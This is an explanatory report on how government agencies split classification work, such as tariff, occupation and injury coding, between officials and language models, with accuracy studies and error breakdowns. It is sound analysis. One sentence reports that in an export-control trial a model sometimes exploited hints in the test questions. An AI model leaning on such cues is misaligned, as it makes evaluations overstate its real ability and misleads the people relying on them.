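# Dividing classification decisions between officials and AI assistants in government

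## What is being decided, and who can decide it?

A classification decision assigns a case to a category in an official scheme and gives it whatever legal or practical effect that category carries. The scheme is the official list of categories with its rules, notes and exclusions. Governments make a great many of these decisions. Customs authorities decide the tariff codes of shipments, statistical offices assign codes to firms and jobs, and benefit offices decide which claimants qualify. Clerks and officials did this work by hand for most of the twentieth century. Computer programs have taken over parts of it since the 1960s, and some agencies now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which can read a free-text description and return a category.

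An agency that adopts such a model has to decide whether the model will propose categories or issue them. A proposed category has no effect until an official decides, while an issued category takes effect without an official deciding the individual case. The final classifier is the person or system whose category takes effect. Who or what should be the final classifier depends a good deal on the kind of decision, and four examples show how much these decisions differ.

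### Four kinds of decision

Customs authorities in over 200 countries use tariff codes based on the Harmonized System, a list of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Customs Duties* (2017), Canadian importers choose among 7,403 classes and give each good a ten-digit number. The choice of code has mostly financial effects. For example, the European Union charges no import duty on unroasted coffee but 7.5 per cent on roasted coffee, according to Grainger's *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies* (2024). In principle, six interpretive rules lead to exactly one correct code for each product, so the classifier has no discretion. But experts and courts read the rules differently, and some goods fit them badly. Grainger mentions a soft toy with an alarm clock sewn into it, which US Customs classified as a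 toy in 2000.

The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks people to describe their work in their own words, and the Bureau assigns occupation codes to over 2 million of these answers a year, according to Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*. A code has almost no effect on the person it describes, but errors matter in the aggregate because the resulting statistics support federal funding and workforce policy. It is not clear that a right code always exists. The Bureau has tested its coding software against "truth" codes assigned by experts, but Gillman and Appel (1994), in *Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau*, conceded that the true code is not always apparent, so a disagreement with the expert is not always an error.

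Deciding whether to release a government record involves far fewer categories and more judgement. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request records from federal agencies, which may withhold material that falls under an exemption. Some exemptions depend on a prediction, such as whether disclosure would interfere with an investigation, and two careful officials can differ about that without either being plainly wrong. A mistaken refusal deprives the requester of material they are legally entitled to, and a mistaken release, which the agency cannot take back, may expose a third party. The volume is large here too. Agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*, and a single request can cover many records.

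Decisions about benefit eligibility affect individuals the most. Part of the test is usually arithmetic, such as whether income falls below a limit, and has a right answer if the facts are known. Another part may call for judgement, such as whether a claimant is fit for work. A large national programme can involve millions of these decisions. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, lists suspended benefits, intrusive investigation, and a shift in the burden of evidence from the state to the individual as possible consequences of a wrong classification in public services. Even if a model were equally accurate at coding occupations and deciding claims, an agency might reasonably let it issue occupation codes but not claim decisions.

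### Five ways to divide the work

Several arrangements are possible between an official working alone and a model working alone. The list below is ordered by how much an agency hands over to the model, from least to most.

1. The model only finds the relevant rules. It fetches the tariff note, the exemption or the regulation, and the official reads it and chooses the category. The official is the final classifier.
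2. The model offers a candidate set, a short list of categories from which the official chooses. The official is still the final classifier, although a correct category that is missing from the list becomes easier to overlook.
3. The model proposes one category, and an official either confirms it or overrides it by choosing another. The official is the final classifier.
4. The model issues the confident cases and refers the rest. Each proposal carries a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely it is to be right, and the agency sets a threshold on that score. The model is the final classifier above the threshold and the official below it.
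5. The model issues everything, and people re-classify an audit sample, a random selection of the issued categories, to measure the error rate. The model is the final classifier in every case, except where the agency goes back and corrects an error that the audit has turned up.

An official who confirms single proposals may be the final classifier only formally. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* uses the term "de facto automation" for arrangements in which the official keeps formal discretion but time limits, screen design or a lack of contrary evidence make acceptance routine. The review therefore recommends that auditors look at actual practice, including how often officials override the model and how long they spend on each case. Statistical offices had a similar problem when people both assigned and checked the codes. Lyberg and Dean (1992) report in *Automated Coding of Survey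 Responses* that verifiers who inspected a colleague's codes often corrected fewer than half of the errors. Having two people code each case independently worked better but was expensive and difficult to administer.

Canadian customs already does something close to issuing first and checking a selection later, with the importer in the model's place. The importer assigns the code, the border agency usually releases the goods without comparing them with the paperwork, and officers verify some of the declarations afterwards. In the United States, the wording of the law instead has the importer propose a classification and customs make the final decision. The U.S. Code's *Entry of merchandise* requires the importer to use "reasonable care" in making entry, which includes declaring a classification, while the U.S. Code's *Appraisement, classification, and liquidation procedure* directs the Customs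 Service to "fix the final classification and rate of duty".

### The same choice before language models

Statistical offices have worked on this division of labour for decades under the name of "coding". Manual coding was slow and unreliable. Lyberg and Dean report that coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years, and that error rates of 10 per cent or more were common for variables with hundreds of categories. The US Census Bureau began coding geographic information by computer in 1963. In 1978 Statistics Sweden applied automated coding to the goods that households listed in an expenditure survey, which Lyberg and Dean count as the first complex application.

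The 1990 US census combined two of the arrangements above. It produced about 22 million written responses about people's work, which the Census Bureau had to sort into 232 industry categories and 504 occupation categories. *Trading MIPS and Memory* (Creecy and Masand, 1992) describes how a program coded the cases it could handle reliably and more than 500 clerks in Kansas City coded the rest. The computer helped the clerks only by letting them search an electronic version of the coding manuals. Gillman and Appel report that the program assigned 57 per cent of the industry codes and 37 per cent of the occupation codes, with error rates of 6.2 and 11.8 per cent. The Bureau had tuned the program to the error rates it expected of its clerks.

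Gillman's 2002 paper for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Decision Criteria For Using Automated Coding In Survey Processing*, separates automated coding, in which a computer assigns codes without human interaction, from manual coding, computer-assisted manual coding and interactive coding, which all need some. He thus distinguishes issuing a code from proposing one. Distinctions among the assisted forms are looser. Lyberg and Dean, for instance, describe computer-assisted coding as a person working interactively with a computer, which merges two of Gillman's four terms. They also point out that "fully" automated systems were partly manual, because people still coded whatever the program could not.

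An agency considering a language model today would recognise most of Gillman's criteria. He asks who will develop the software, what error rate is acceptable, how the organisation will control errors, what share of cases the system must classify, how much maintenance it will need, and what new resources someone must build for it. These questions cover cost, error and upkeep, as expected for survey processing. A benefit office would also have to ask, at a minimum, how a mistake would affect the claimant.

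The language model that the Census Bureau put into production in late 2025 fits the same pattern. Until 2012 a clerk reviewed every case in the American Community Survey. After that, an older program matched answers against a dictionary of phrases, issued codes when its confidence was high, and left around 70 per cent of cases to clerks. The new model also refers low-confidence cases to clerks, but it raised the share of cases in which software issues both the industry and the occupation code from 28 to 52 per cent. Beckhusen and colleagues estimate that this reduces clerical work by 500,000 cases a year. They chose a setting with an error rate of about 6 per cent, the maximum that the Bureau allows its clerks.

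### Accuracy, agreement and the two directions of error

An error rate of 6 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes and what the agency counted as correct. The table below uses invented counts for a benefit office that tests a model on 1,000 claims, after a careful review has established the right outcome for each.

| | Claimant is eligible | Claimant is not eligible | Total |
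|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model chooses "eligible" | 170 | 50 | 220 |
| Model chooses "not eligible" | 30 | 750 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model chose the correct category, here 170 plus 750 out of 1,000, or 92 per cent. In the other 80 cases, the model wrongly classed 50 people as eligible (false positives) and 30 as ineligible (false negatives). Those 30 are 15 per cent of the people entitled to the benefit, which the overall accuracy does not show. A model that rejected every claim would still be 80 per cent accurate on these cases, because 800 of the 1,000 claimants do not qualify.

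In a scheme with many categories, each mistake puts an item in the wrong category and leaves it out of the right one. If roasted coffee is given the code for unroasted coffee, either the importer pays too much duty or the treasury collects too little, depending on the two duty rates.

Establishing the right outcome for 1,000 claims takes time and skilled people. It is much easier to compare the model's decisions with those officials have already made and calculate the agreement rate, the share of cases in which both chose the same category. But agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose the officials got 100 of these 1,000 claims wrong. If the model's 80 errors all fall on other claims, the model and the officials agree in 820 cases, or 82 per cent. If the model instead repeats 80 of the officials' errors, they agree in 980 cases, or 98 per cent. The model is 92 per cent accurate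 either way.

Models often learn from past decisions, so they come to share those mistakes. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the recorded ones, whether or not the records are correct. Scattered errors tend to have little influence because they follow no pattern, but a habitual error looks like a rule. For example, white chocolate that contains cocoa butter but no cocoa belongs under the tariff heading for sugar confectionery, yet a busy office could easily keep filing it under chocolate. A model trained on that office's records would learn to do the same. If the office then tested the model on more of its own records, the test would count the wrong heading as correct.

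The Census Bureau trained its new model on answers that clerks had coded in 2024, so the model's codes will reflect some of the clerks' habits as well as their skill. People also copy old decisions. Customs professionals described shortcuts to Grainger that included "We used this code last time."

Canadian customs records give some idea of how much error an archive can hold. Grainger cites the Auditor General of Canada for an estimate that 20 per cent of goods imported in the fiscal year 2015–16 were misclassified. The audit's own finding was narrower, that importers had misclassified about 20 per cent of the specific goods the border agency checked. Some of the checks were random, but others targeted imports that the agency already thought risky, so the figure may not hold for all imports. It also measures mistakes by importers and their brokers, not by officials. Over 15 years of these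 checks, the rate stayed above 20 per cent.

No one could have corrected Canada's import records just by reading them. The Auditor General of Canada analysed 2.5 million records from the first three months of 2016 to see whether the codes matched the descriptions of the goods. The auditors had to set aside 1.1 million because importers had used one code for many different goods. Of the remaining 1.4 million, 74 per cent had descriptions too poor to judge the code by, and almost 30,000 were described only as "sets" or "kits". Auditors could therefore check only about one in seven of the original records from the description. An AI model given only these records would face the same limit, however accurately it applied the tariff.

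A better benchmark requires people to reclassify a sample. The Census Bureau did this in 1986 with 132,247 responses from the 1980 census. Clerks coded each response three times, and experts then reviewed the results. Creecy and Masand used that sample to train their own system, and the Bureau used it to test the program that later coded the 1990 census.

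## How does a retrieval-augmented assistant arrive at a category?

A retrieval-augmented assistant works from the classification scheme. It first fetches passages or candidate categories from a chosen collection, such as a tariff and its notes, and a language model then picks a category with that material in its prompt. A model that learns from past decisions, by contrast, needs a large archive of them and reproduces the archive's mistakes. It also cannot assign a category that the archive lacks, which becomes a problem whenever an agency revises its scheme.

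A language model can also try to name the category without consulting any documents, but it may have learned little of the scheme in training. Wang, Tan and Chen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, tested DeepSeek V3.2 on classifying 300 items of school equipment under an official coding standard. The model got fewer than 1 per cent right without any documents, and about 86 per cent right when an ordinary search supplied passages from the standard and the codes attached to them.

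### From a description to a code

*ClassifAI*, from the Data Science Campus of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes a simple assistant of this kind. The ONS built this experimental tool to assign industry codes to answers from labour market surveys. It works in five steps.

1. Developers split the scheme into short passages, in this case descriptions of industries and lists of the activities that belong to each. A small language model called MiniLM turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
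2. The same small model turns the survey answer into a vector. The answer consists of a job title, a job description and a description of what the employer does.
3. The program finds the passages whose vectors lie nearest to the answer's. The codes attached to those passages form the candidate set.
4. A larger general-purpose model, Gemini-Pro, reads the answer and the candidates' descriptions and picks the code that fits best. Its instructions tell it to return "uncodable" if it cannot decide with confidence.
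5. The output has fixed fields, which hold the chosen code, the candidates with an estimated likelihood for each, and the model's reasoning. If the model could not choose a code, the output includes a follow-up question that might settle the matter.

The ONS tested the tool on survey answers from October 2023 to March 2024. It agreed with clerical coders slightly more often than an older statistical method did. Much stronger models have since replaced Gemini-Pro, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but later systems have kept the basic design. Developers also tried giving the model the entire index instead of a short list, and letting it rely on its own knowledge of the scheme. ONS Data Science Campus reports that both approaches did worse than the short list.

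How developers split the scheme affects what the search can find. If they cut it into passages of equal length, a category's title may end up in one passage and its exclusions in another. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoided this by making one passage for each occupation group, containing its definition, tasks, examples and notes. Their assistant, which codes job descriptions from health studies, retrieves the 30 nearest of 523 passages. A language model narrows these to five using written coding rules, then picks one. Because the model's answer can vary for the same description, the assistant repeats both of the model's steps five times and takes the most frequent answer.

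A short list helps because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt and sometimes favour an option simply because it comes first. But a short list is also more likely to omit the right category, especially if that is one of the residual categories most schemes have for whatever is "not elsewhere classified". Their descriptions resemble nothing in particular, so a search based on similarity of meaning tends to miss them. Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence*, had this problem when they gave models 20 candidate codes for each job. They solved it by always adding the closest residual category to the list.

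A model may also write down a code that does not exist. In *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested small models that a container terminal could run on its own computers. Without further training, the best of them found the right six-digit tariff code for only 31 per cent of goods, and the models frequently invented codes. Kim and colleagues then restricted their model so that after the digits "39", for example, it could only continue with digits that lead to a real code. The model then always produces a valid code, though it may still choose the wrong one.

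### The French recoding study

Insee, the French national statistics institute, has published a breakdown of where such an assistant goes wrong. Every French business has a code from NACE, the European Union's classification of economic activities. The EU revises NACE about every 15 years, and Insee had to move from version 2.0 to version 2.1. Since 2023 it has used a conventional classifier trained on 2.7 million businesses with old codes. It had very few businesses with new codes to train a replacement on.

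An official correspondence table shows which new codes can replace each old one. Three quarters of the old codes have only one possible replacement, so a simple lookup is enough. The remaining quarter each have two to five possible replacements, and these codes accounted for 52 per cent of the training data, or about 1.4 million records. For each of those records, a person or a program had to read the description to choose the new code.

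About 25 experts coded roughly 30,000 of these difficult cases by hand to give Insee a reference set. To measure how often experts agree, Insee also had three of them code the same cases without seeing the existing answer. All three chose the same code in 62 per cent of cases, and at least two did in 96 per cent. The reference set is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide, and Insee attributes a substantial share of the models' apparent errors to ambiguous descriptions or mistakes in the old codes.

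Insee's main method looked up a business's old code in the correspondence table and gave the model the possible new codes with their official explanatory notes. In one example, the candidates were physiotherapy, traditional and complementary medicine, and other human health activities. The model had to choose from the list or declare the description uncodable. Insee compared this with a standard retrieval method, which searched the whole scheme for five candidates without using the old code.

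The assistant can only be right if the correct code is in the candidate set and the model then picks it. This gives a simple formula:

accuracy = share of cases with the right code in the candidate set × share of those cases in which the model picks it

The table below shows both factors for the same model, Qwen3-6-35B, on 28,499 cases from the reference set.

| | Candidates from the official table | Candidates from a search |
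|---|---:|---:|
| Right code is in the candidate set | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Model picks it when it is there | 83.4% | 78.1% |
| Overall accuracy | about 75% | about 65% |

A model that picked the right code whenever it was among the options could have reached at most 90.0 per cent accuracy with the official table and 83.5 per cent with the search. The official table missed the right code mostly because the business's old code was already wrong, so it passes on past errors much as a model trained on past decisions does. The search doesn't depend on past decisions, and an agency could use it for an entirely new scheme, but here it was about ten percentage points less accurate.

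Insee concludes that the search is the bottleneck. Its slides put the gap between the two candidate sets at 6.5 points and the gap in the model's choices at 3 points, but the figures in its table give 5.3 points for the choices. If the model had received the official candidates but chosen no better than it did from the search results, its accuracy would have been 90.0 per cent × 78.1 per cent, or about 70 per cent. So better candidates and better choices each account for roughly half of the ten-point difference. A plausible reason for the better choices is that search results all resemble the description, which makes them harder to tell apart.

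Insee found no overall benefit from lengthening the list of candidate codes. The right code was on the list more often, but the model was less likely to pick it when it was there, and the two effects cancelled out. The institute recommends improving the search itself.

Accuracy rose to 78.3 per cent when Insee took a majority vote of three models. Individually, Qwen3-6-35B and Gemma4-26B each reached 75.2 per cent with the official candidates, and a version of Qwen that reasons before it answers reached 75.7 per cent. The vote required running every case through all three models, and the reasoning version was about ten times slower than the others.

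Insee also had each model attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to its answer, so that doubtful cases could be set aside. This did not work for any of the three. The models were overconfident, and their scores for right and wrong answers overlapped. Raising the threshold removed cases faster than it improved accuracy on the rest. An agency that automatically issued every category scoring above a threshold would therefore gain little protection from it. The models' labels for whether a description could be coded at all were somewhat more useful. Accuracy was between 78 and 80 per cent on the cases labelled codable, compared with 75 to 76 per cent on all cases. The finding on confidence scores covers only those that models report themselves, and other ways of scoring confidence exist.

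Insee used language models to recode about 1 million of the difficult records and used the lookup table to recode another 1.3 million. It then trained a new conventional classifier on all of these records, which was about 80 per cent accurate on a representative test set. This classifier is much smaller than the language models and does the routine coding. Experts checked few of the labels it was trained on, so the reference set of 30,000 is the main safeguard against systematic mistakes.

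### Finding the right code is often the easier part

The same breakdown looks different for the occupation coding assistant that Langezaal and colleagues tested on 36,062 job descriptions from a study of lymphoma in eastern Asia. The right code was among the first 30 candidates in 87.8 per cent of cases and among the final five in 69.4 per cent, but the assistant chose it in only 42.6 per cent. The model therefore picked the right code in roughly six out of ten cases where it was one of the five. This final choice added very little, because the narrowing step had already ranked the right code first in 41.4 per cent of cases.

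These figures are low, but existing coding tools scored only 18 to 26 per cent on the same data, and human coders at different centres agreed in only 51 to 56 per cent of cases. A larger model might do better, but the researchers chose a small one, Qwen3-14B, so that study centres could run it on their own machines without sending participants' data elsewhere.

Some of the errors would be difficult for any model to avoid. For instance, the international scheme has one code for bookkeepers and another for accounting and bookkeeping clerks. The tasks are nearly the same, and the two codes differ mainly in skill level, which people rarely mention when they describe their job. The assistant classified only 2.3 per cent of the bookkeepers correctly and coded more than half of them as clerks. In many of these cases it probably had both codes on its list, but the description did not include the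 skill level needed to choose between them.

Rossow and colleagues had more success in Zambia. The models they tested matched senior officials' occupation codes for 60 to 63 per cent of 1,000 survey responses, at least ten percentage points more than the enumerators who had coded the answers in the field. The comparison favours the models a little, because the researchers had studied early errors and added 11 worked examples to the prompt, while the enumerators were coding during interviews with codebooks of more than 300 pages. Many of the remaining mismatches came from incomplete descriptions or mistakes in the officials' codes.

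### Why a relevant passage may not apply

Customs classification is also difficult because the rules interact. The tariff divides goods into sections, chapters, four-digit headings and six-digit subheadings. Legal notes attached to a section or chapter apply to everything in it. Some notes define what the chapter covers. Others exclude particular goods and assign them to a different heading, or determine which of two headings takes priority when both seem to fit.

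*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a classifier can go wrong with a reel of 3D-printer filament made of polylactic acid and 1.75 mm thick. The classifier first has to check that no section or chapter note places the product elsewhere. Plastics belong in chapter 39, whose notes give a product's form priority over its material, so plastic filament more than 1 mm thick belongs under heading 39.16, whatever plastic it is made of. A search of the chapter will readily turn up subheading 3907.70, which names polylactic acid but covers it only in primary forms, such as granules or powder.

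The passage about polylactic acid is highly relevant to the product but does not apply to it. A search that ranks passages by similarity of meaning cannot detect this, because it measures how closely two texts resemble each other, not whether a product meets a legal condition in the tariff. The note that determines the classification may not mention polylactic acid or 3D printers, so the search may never pass it to the model.

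Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for Chinese customs, designed their system around this problem, with six fixed stages. A language model first extracts the product's material, form and function from the description. A search then retrieves about 40 headings, using both keywords, which work well for rare nouns, and vectors, which can match different wordings. The model cuts these to about ten using the heading texts alone. The system then loads the section and chapter notes that bear on the remaining headings, and the model can now demote a heading because of a single exclusion. This leaves three headings. The system then works out the subheading. Finally, it returns three codes, each with a confidence score, arguments for and against, and word-for-word quotations from the notes.

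The system nevertheless put the filament under 3907.70. Zhang and colleagues say that their ranking stage sometimes fails to reflect that form takes priority over material, and their breakdown of errors suggests that this kind of mistake is common. On a test of 632 products, the search retrieved the right heading for 597, or 94 per cent. The system ranked that heading first for 474 of those 597, or 79 per cent, so its overall accuracy at four digits was 75 per cent. Of the 158 errors, 123 happened after the search had found the right heading, so improving the search would help this system much less than applying the rules better.

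Two other teams have tried to build the rules into the search. In *HSGraphAgent*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store the tariff as a network in which exclusions are links between headings. When the model selects a heading that excludes the product, the system redirects it to the heading where the product belongs. They report consistent improvements over ordinary retrieval.

The system by Wang and colleagues moves down the tariff one level at a time. At each step, the model compares only the branches directly below its current position and their notes, definitions and exclusions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plug-in hybrid car with a 2.5-litre petrol engine. The engine size suggests a subheading for cars with only a petrol engine, but the electric motor rules this out. The charging socket then rules out the subheading for hybrids that owners cannot plug in.

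Wang and colleagues tested this design on two sets of 370 products, using DeepSeek V3.2 throughout. The easier set contained products whose code usually follows from the category descriptions. The harder set contained products that resemble goods in a neighbouring category but differ in a detail such as thickness or alloy content. Their system classified 90.4 per cent of the easy products and 58.3 per cent of the hard ones correctly. Ordinary retrieval scored 72.8 and 31.4 per cent, and the best competing method on each set scored 80.5 and 47.9 per cent.

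The stepwise system did only slightly better than ordinary retrieval on a list of goods subject to export controls, scoring 78.6 per cent against 78.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that ordinary retrieval is often sufficient when the categories have distinctive descriptions. Because the stepwise system works downwards, a wrong choice near the top excludes the right answer. On the hard products, the system chose wrongly at the first level in about 15 per cent of cases.

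### How accurate are the tariff systems?

The most widely comparable results come from *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a public test of 632 products from a large online shopping platform, with realistic and often messy descriptions. Two experts classified each product to ten digits, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The best system combined GPT-5 with SmolAgents, a program that lets a model search the web and use other tools. It found the right ten-digit code for 46.8 per cent of products, compared with 95.0 per cent for experienced human experts.

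Searching helped GPT-5 mostly with the last four digits of the code, which vary from country to country. It did not help the model choose the right chapter, which the first two digits identify. On its own, with access to the product images, GPT-5 got the first two digits right for 82.1 per cent of products and all ten for 29.3 per cent. With SmolAgents, which let it search, the share with all ten digits right rose to 46.8 per cent, while the share with the first two right stayed the same.

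Yang and colleagues also gave the systems the written rules that experts use to apply the tariff. This lowered the accuracy of SmolAgents by three points and raised that of another system by less than two, so adding rules to the prompt is evidently not enough. *HSCodeComp* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the team's paper on the test, published at a conference in July 2026, reported that systems often settled on a broad category too early and that longer reasoning frequently made the answers worse. The best score was still 46.8 per cent. That score came from a 2025 model, and newer models may well do better.

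Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained an open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, on more than 18,000 rulings in which US customs had told importers how to classify a product, and used no retrieval. On 200 other rulings, the model found the right ten-digit code in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-5-Thinking. At six digits the scores were 57.5 and 55.5 per cent, a difference of four products. Training on US rulings thus helped mainly with the last four digits, which are specific to the United States.

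This test may be easier than real work in one respect. Yuvraj and Devarakonda had another model write the product descriptions from the rulings, which already contained the answers and the reasons for them, so the descriptions are likely to include the facts that decided each case. But importers tend to request rulings on products that are hard to classify, which may make the test harder than real work.

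The table below collects the main scores, as percentages of products classified correctly.

| System | Model | Date | Test | Six digits | Ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ATLAS (Yuvraj and Devarakonda) | Trained LLaMA-3.3-70B | September 2025 | 200 US rulings | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| No tools (Yuvraj and Devarakonda) | GPT-5-Thinking | September 2025 | 200 US rulings | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| No tools, with images (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | October 2025 | HSCodeComp | 60.0 | 29.3 |
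| SmolAgents, with images (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | October 2025 | HSCodeComp | 62.4 | 46.8 |
| Six-stage workflow (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-plus | May 2026 | HSCodeComp | 64.2 | not tested |
| Stepwise search (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2 | July 2026 | 370 hard products | 58.3 | not tested |
| Stepwise search (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2 | July 2026 | 370 easy products | 90.4 | not tested |

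The last two rows show that scores from different tests are not comparable. The three systems tested on HSCodeComp differ little at six digits. The six-stage workflow scored less than two points higher than SmolAgents, and the two used different models, so it is unclear whether the workflow's design explains the difference. The workflow does make it easier for officials to trace a decision, because every stage leaves a record. Its three suggestions also included the right six-digit code for 78.3 per cent of products. This matters if an official makes the final choice, although the list would still lack the right code for more than one product in five.

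HSCodeComp's reference codes may contain errors. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 226 products for which their system and the reference disagreed at six digits. They judged the system's code better supported by the rules in 96 cases and the reference code in 34. In another 83 cases professionals could reasonably disagree, and the remaining 13 had faulty data. The paper reports a corrected accuracy of about 85.8 per cent for the system, counting the 96 and the 13 as correct, but these counts give about 81.5 per cent.

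Even the lower figure probably overstates the system's accuracy. The review covered only disagreements, so it could not find products that the system and the reference had both misclassified. A language model also judged each case before the human expert did. Yang and colleagues had asked another expert to reclassify a tenth of the products, and this expert disagreed with 2 per cent of the codes. That low rate is hard to reconcile with 96 doubtful codes out of 632, unless the platform's experts share habits that an outsider would question. The accuracy of these systems at six digits will remain uncertain until independent experts review the whole set.

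There is less evidence on newer models. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, describes a small 2026 trial in which it asked Claude Opus 4.8 to classify products under US export controls and let it look up the regulations. In one case, the model correctly combined an entry in the control list with a definition from another part of the rules, the kind of step that simpler systems get wrong. IAPS did not calculate an accuracy rate. It also noticed that the model sometimes used hints in the question, for example when a product description listed exactly the technical values needed to apply the relevant entry.

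Several of these tests are weakened by their use of tidy product descriptions. Wang and colleagues revised or removed products whose descriptions were ambiguous or lacked a decisive detail, so every remaining product had a clear answer. Their system can flag a case as too uncertain to classify, but the test included no such cases. Customs offices have many of them, as the Canadian auditors found, and retrieval from the tariff cannot supply missing facts about the goods.

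## When is it reasonable to let the model issue the category?

A model can be a reasonable final classifier even if it makes some mistakes, because the staff who would otherwise do the work make them too. If the model makes fewer, an agency that still has an official decide every case will get more wrong categories and pay more for them. This is the strongest argument for letting a model issue categories, and good evidence supports it for some kinds of routine coding.

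Consistency is another advantage. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, reports that when regional experts at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) coded the same workplace injuries, pairs of experts agreed on average only 70.4 per cent of the time. The code for an injury may therefore depend on who reads the form. A conventional classifier, unlike many language models, always gives the same text the same code. But if it follows a bad rule, it will apply that rule consistently too.

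Models are also fast and cheap to run. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) estimates that BLS spent 25,000 hours a year on the initial coding of about 300,000 injuries, or five minutes per case, not counting time spent checking for errors. A model can do this much faster, and it can recode the whole archive if the agency later discovers a mistake. Staff then have more time for the cases that need a phone call or a second opinion.

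A model that is wrong in a third of cases may be the better choice if the realistic alternative is less accurate. The staff it would replace are often less expert than the people who set the benchmark. In Zambia, the models that Rossow and colleagues tested chose the right industry code for 57 to 66 per cent of survey responses, well ahead of the enumerators who had coded them in the field. In an earlier Zambian trial by the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation, GPT-4 Turbo also beat the enumerators on industry codes, without a codebook or worked examples, although its results on occupation codes were mixed.

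### Workplace injuries in the United States

BLS has let a model issue codes for longer than most agencies have, and has published unusually detailed tests. In its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, employers briefly describe the worker's job title, what the worker was doing, what happened, what the injury was, and which object or substance caused it. BLS turns each description into six codes, for the occupation, nature of the injury, part of the body, event, source and any secondary source. In one of Measure's examples, a nurse strains their lower back trying to catch a patient who has slipped. The codes record a registered nurse, a strain, the lower back, overexertion in catching, and the patient as the source.

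Simple rules do not get far with such text. The 2011 survey included 10,325 janitors and cleaners with more than 2,000 different job titles, and over 80 per cent of these cases had a title containing neither "janitor" nor "cleaner". Measure therefore trained statistical models on cases that BLS staff had already coded. One of them, logistic regression, learns how strongly each word or pair of words points to each code. It adds these weights into a score for every possible code, then converts the scores into probabilities:

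probability of a code = e^(score of that code) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all codes

The model chooses the code with the highest probability, which also serves as its confidence score.

For the 2014 test, Measure set aside 1,000 cases from the 2011 survey and trained the models on 260,000 others. Three trained BLS coders coded each test case without seeing the existing code. Logistic regression matched the existing codes more often than the coders did on all five tasks he tested, by 13 percentage points for occupation and one to four points for the rest. The comparison favoured the model, because it had learned from codes produced by the same process as those used to score the test.

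The 2017 paper used a better benchmark. Three experts in different regions coded each of 1,000 cases from scratch, and national experts settled their disagreements. Measure then compared these answers with the codes BLS had originally assigned to the same cases in 2011. Those codes had already passed automatic checks and regional and national reviews, so the test compared the models with the whole manual process, not just a single coder. The table shows the percentage of codes that were right.

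| Code | Manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | not tested | 85.0 |

The neural network, a more flexible model trained on 1.2 million cases, made an estimated 39 per cent fewer errors than the manual process. It had learned from codes produced by that same process, including the mistakes, so a model can become more accurate than the people who supplied its examples. The network also did better on a measure that gives rare codes the same weight as common ones, so its lead did not come only from routine injuries. But when it had to code every case, it assigned the wrong event code about 30 per cent of the time.

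Some errors may be unavoidable. A worker described only as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two codes, and Measure points out that only changing the survey or the classification scheme could remove such ambiguity.

BLS lets the model assign a code only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and people code the rest. Measure describes choosing the threshold by testing which value gave the best overall quality. In 2014 the model assigned 26 per cent of occupation codes and no codes of any other kind, and in the first two years BLS coders still reviewed the codes it had assigned. BLS extended the model to the other kinds of code over the next few years. By 2019 it was assigning about 85 per cent of all codes, according to BLS, and for 2021 and 2022 about 92 per cent. BLS replaced logistic regression with a neural network for the 2018 survey, and in 2021 moved to a transformer, the design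 that underlies today's language models.

In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a presentation on the first five years, Measure's advice for handling the unexpected was to move slowly, keep people involved, and continually check a held-back sample of cases.

The model had learned from injuries and illnesses recorded before the Covid-19 pandemic. A threshold might not have stopped it from miscoding Covid cases, because a model can be confident about a case unlike any it has learned from. For the 2020 survey, BLS instead had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". BLS says it did this because the cases were new and there were many of them. Across the six tasks, the average share of codes that the model assigned fell from 85 to about 66 per cent, then recovered after BLS added Covid cases to the training data.

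Measure warned in 2017 that new classification systems might force BLS to return to manual coding until it had enough examples. For the 2023 survey, BLS adopted a new version of its injury classification and had to convert its training data. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* lists the effect on each task.

| Code | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occupation | 83% | 89% |
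| Nature of injury | 95% | 72% |
| Part of body | 95% | 82% |
| Event | 93% | 81% |
| Source | 92% | 84% |
| Secondary source | 94% | 79% |

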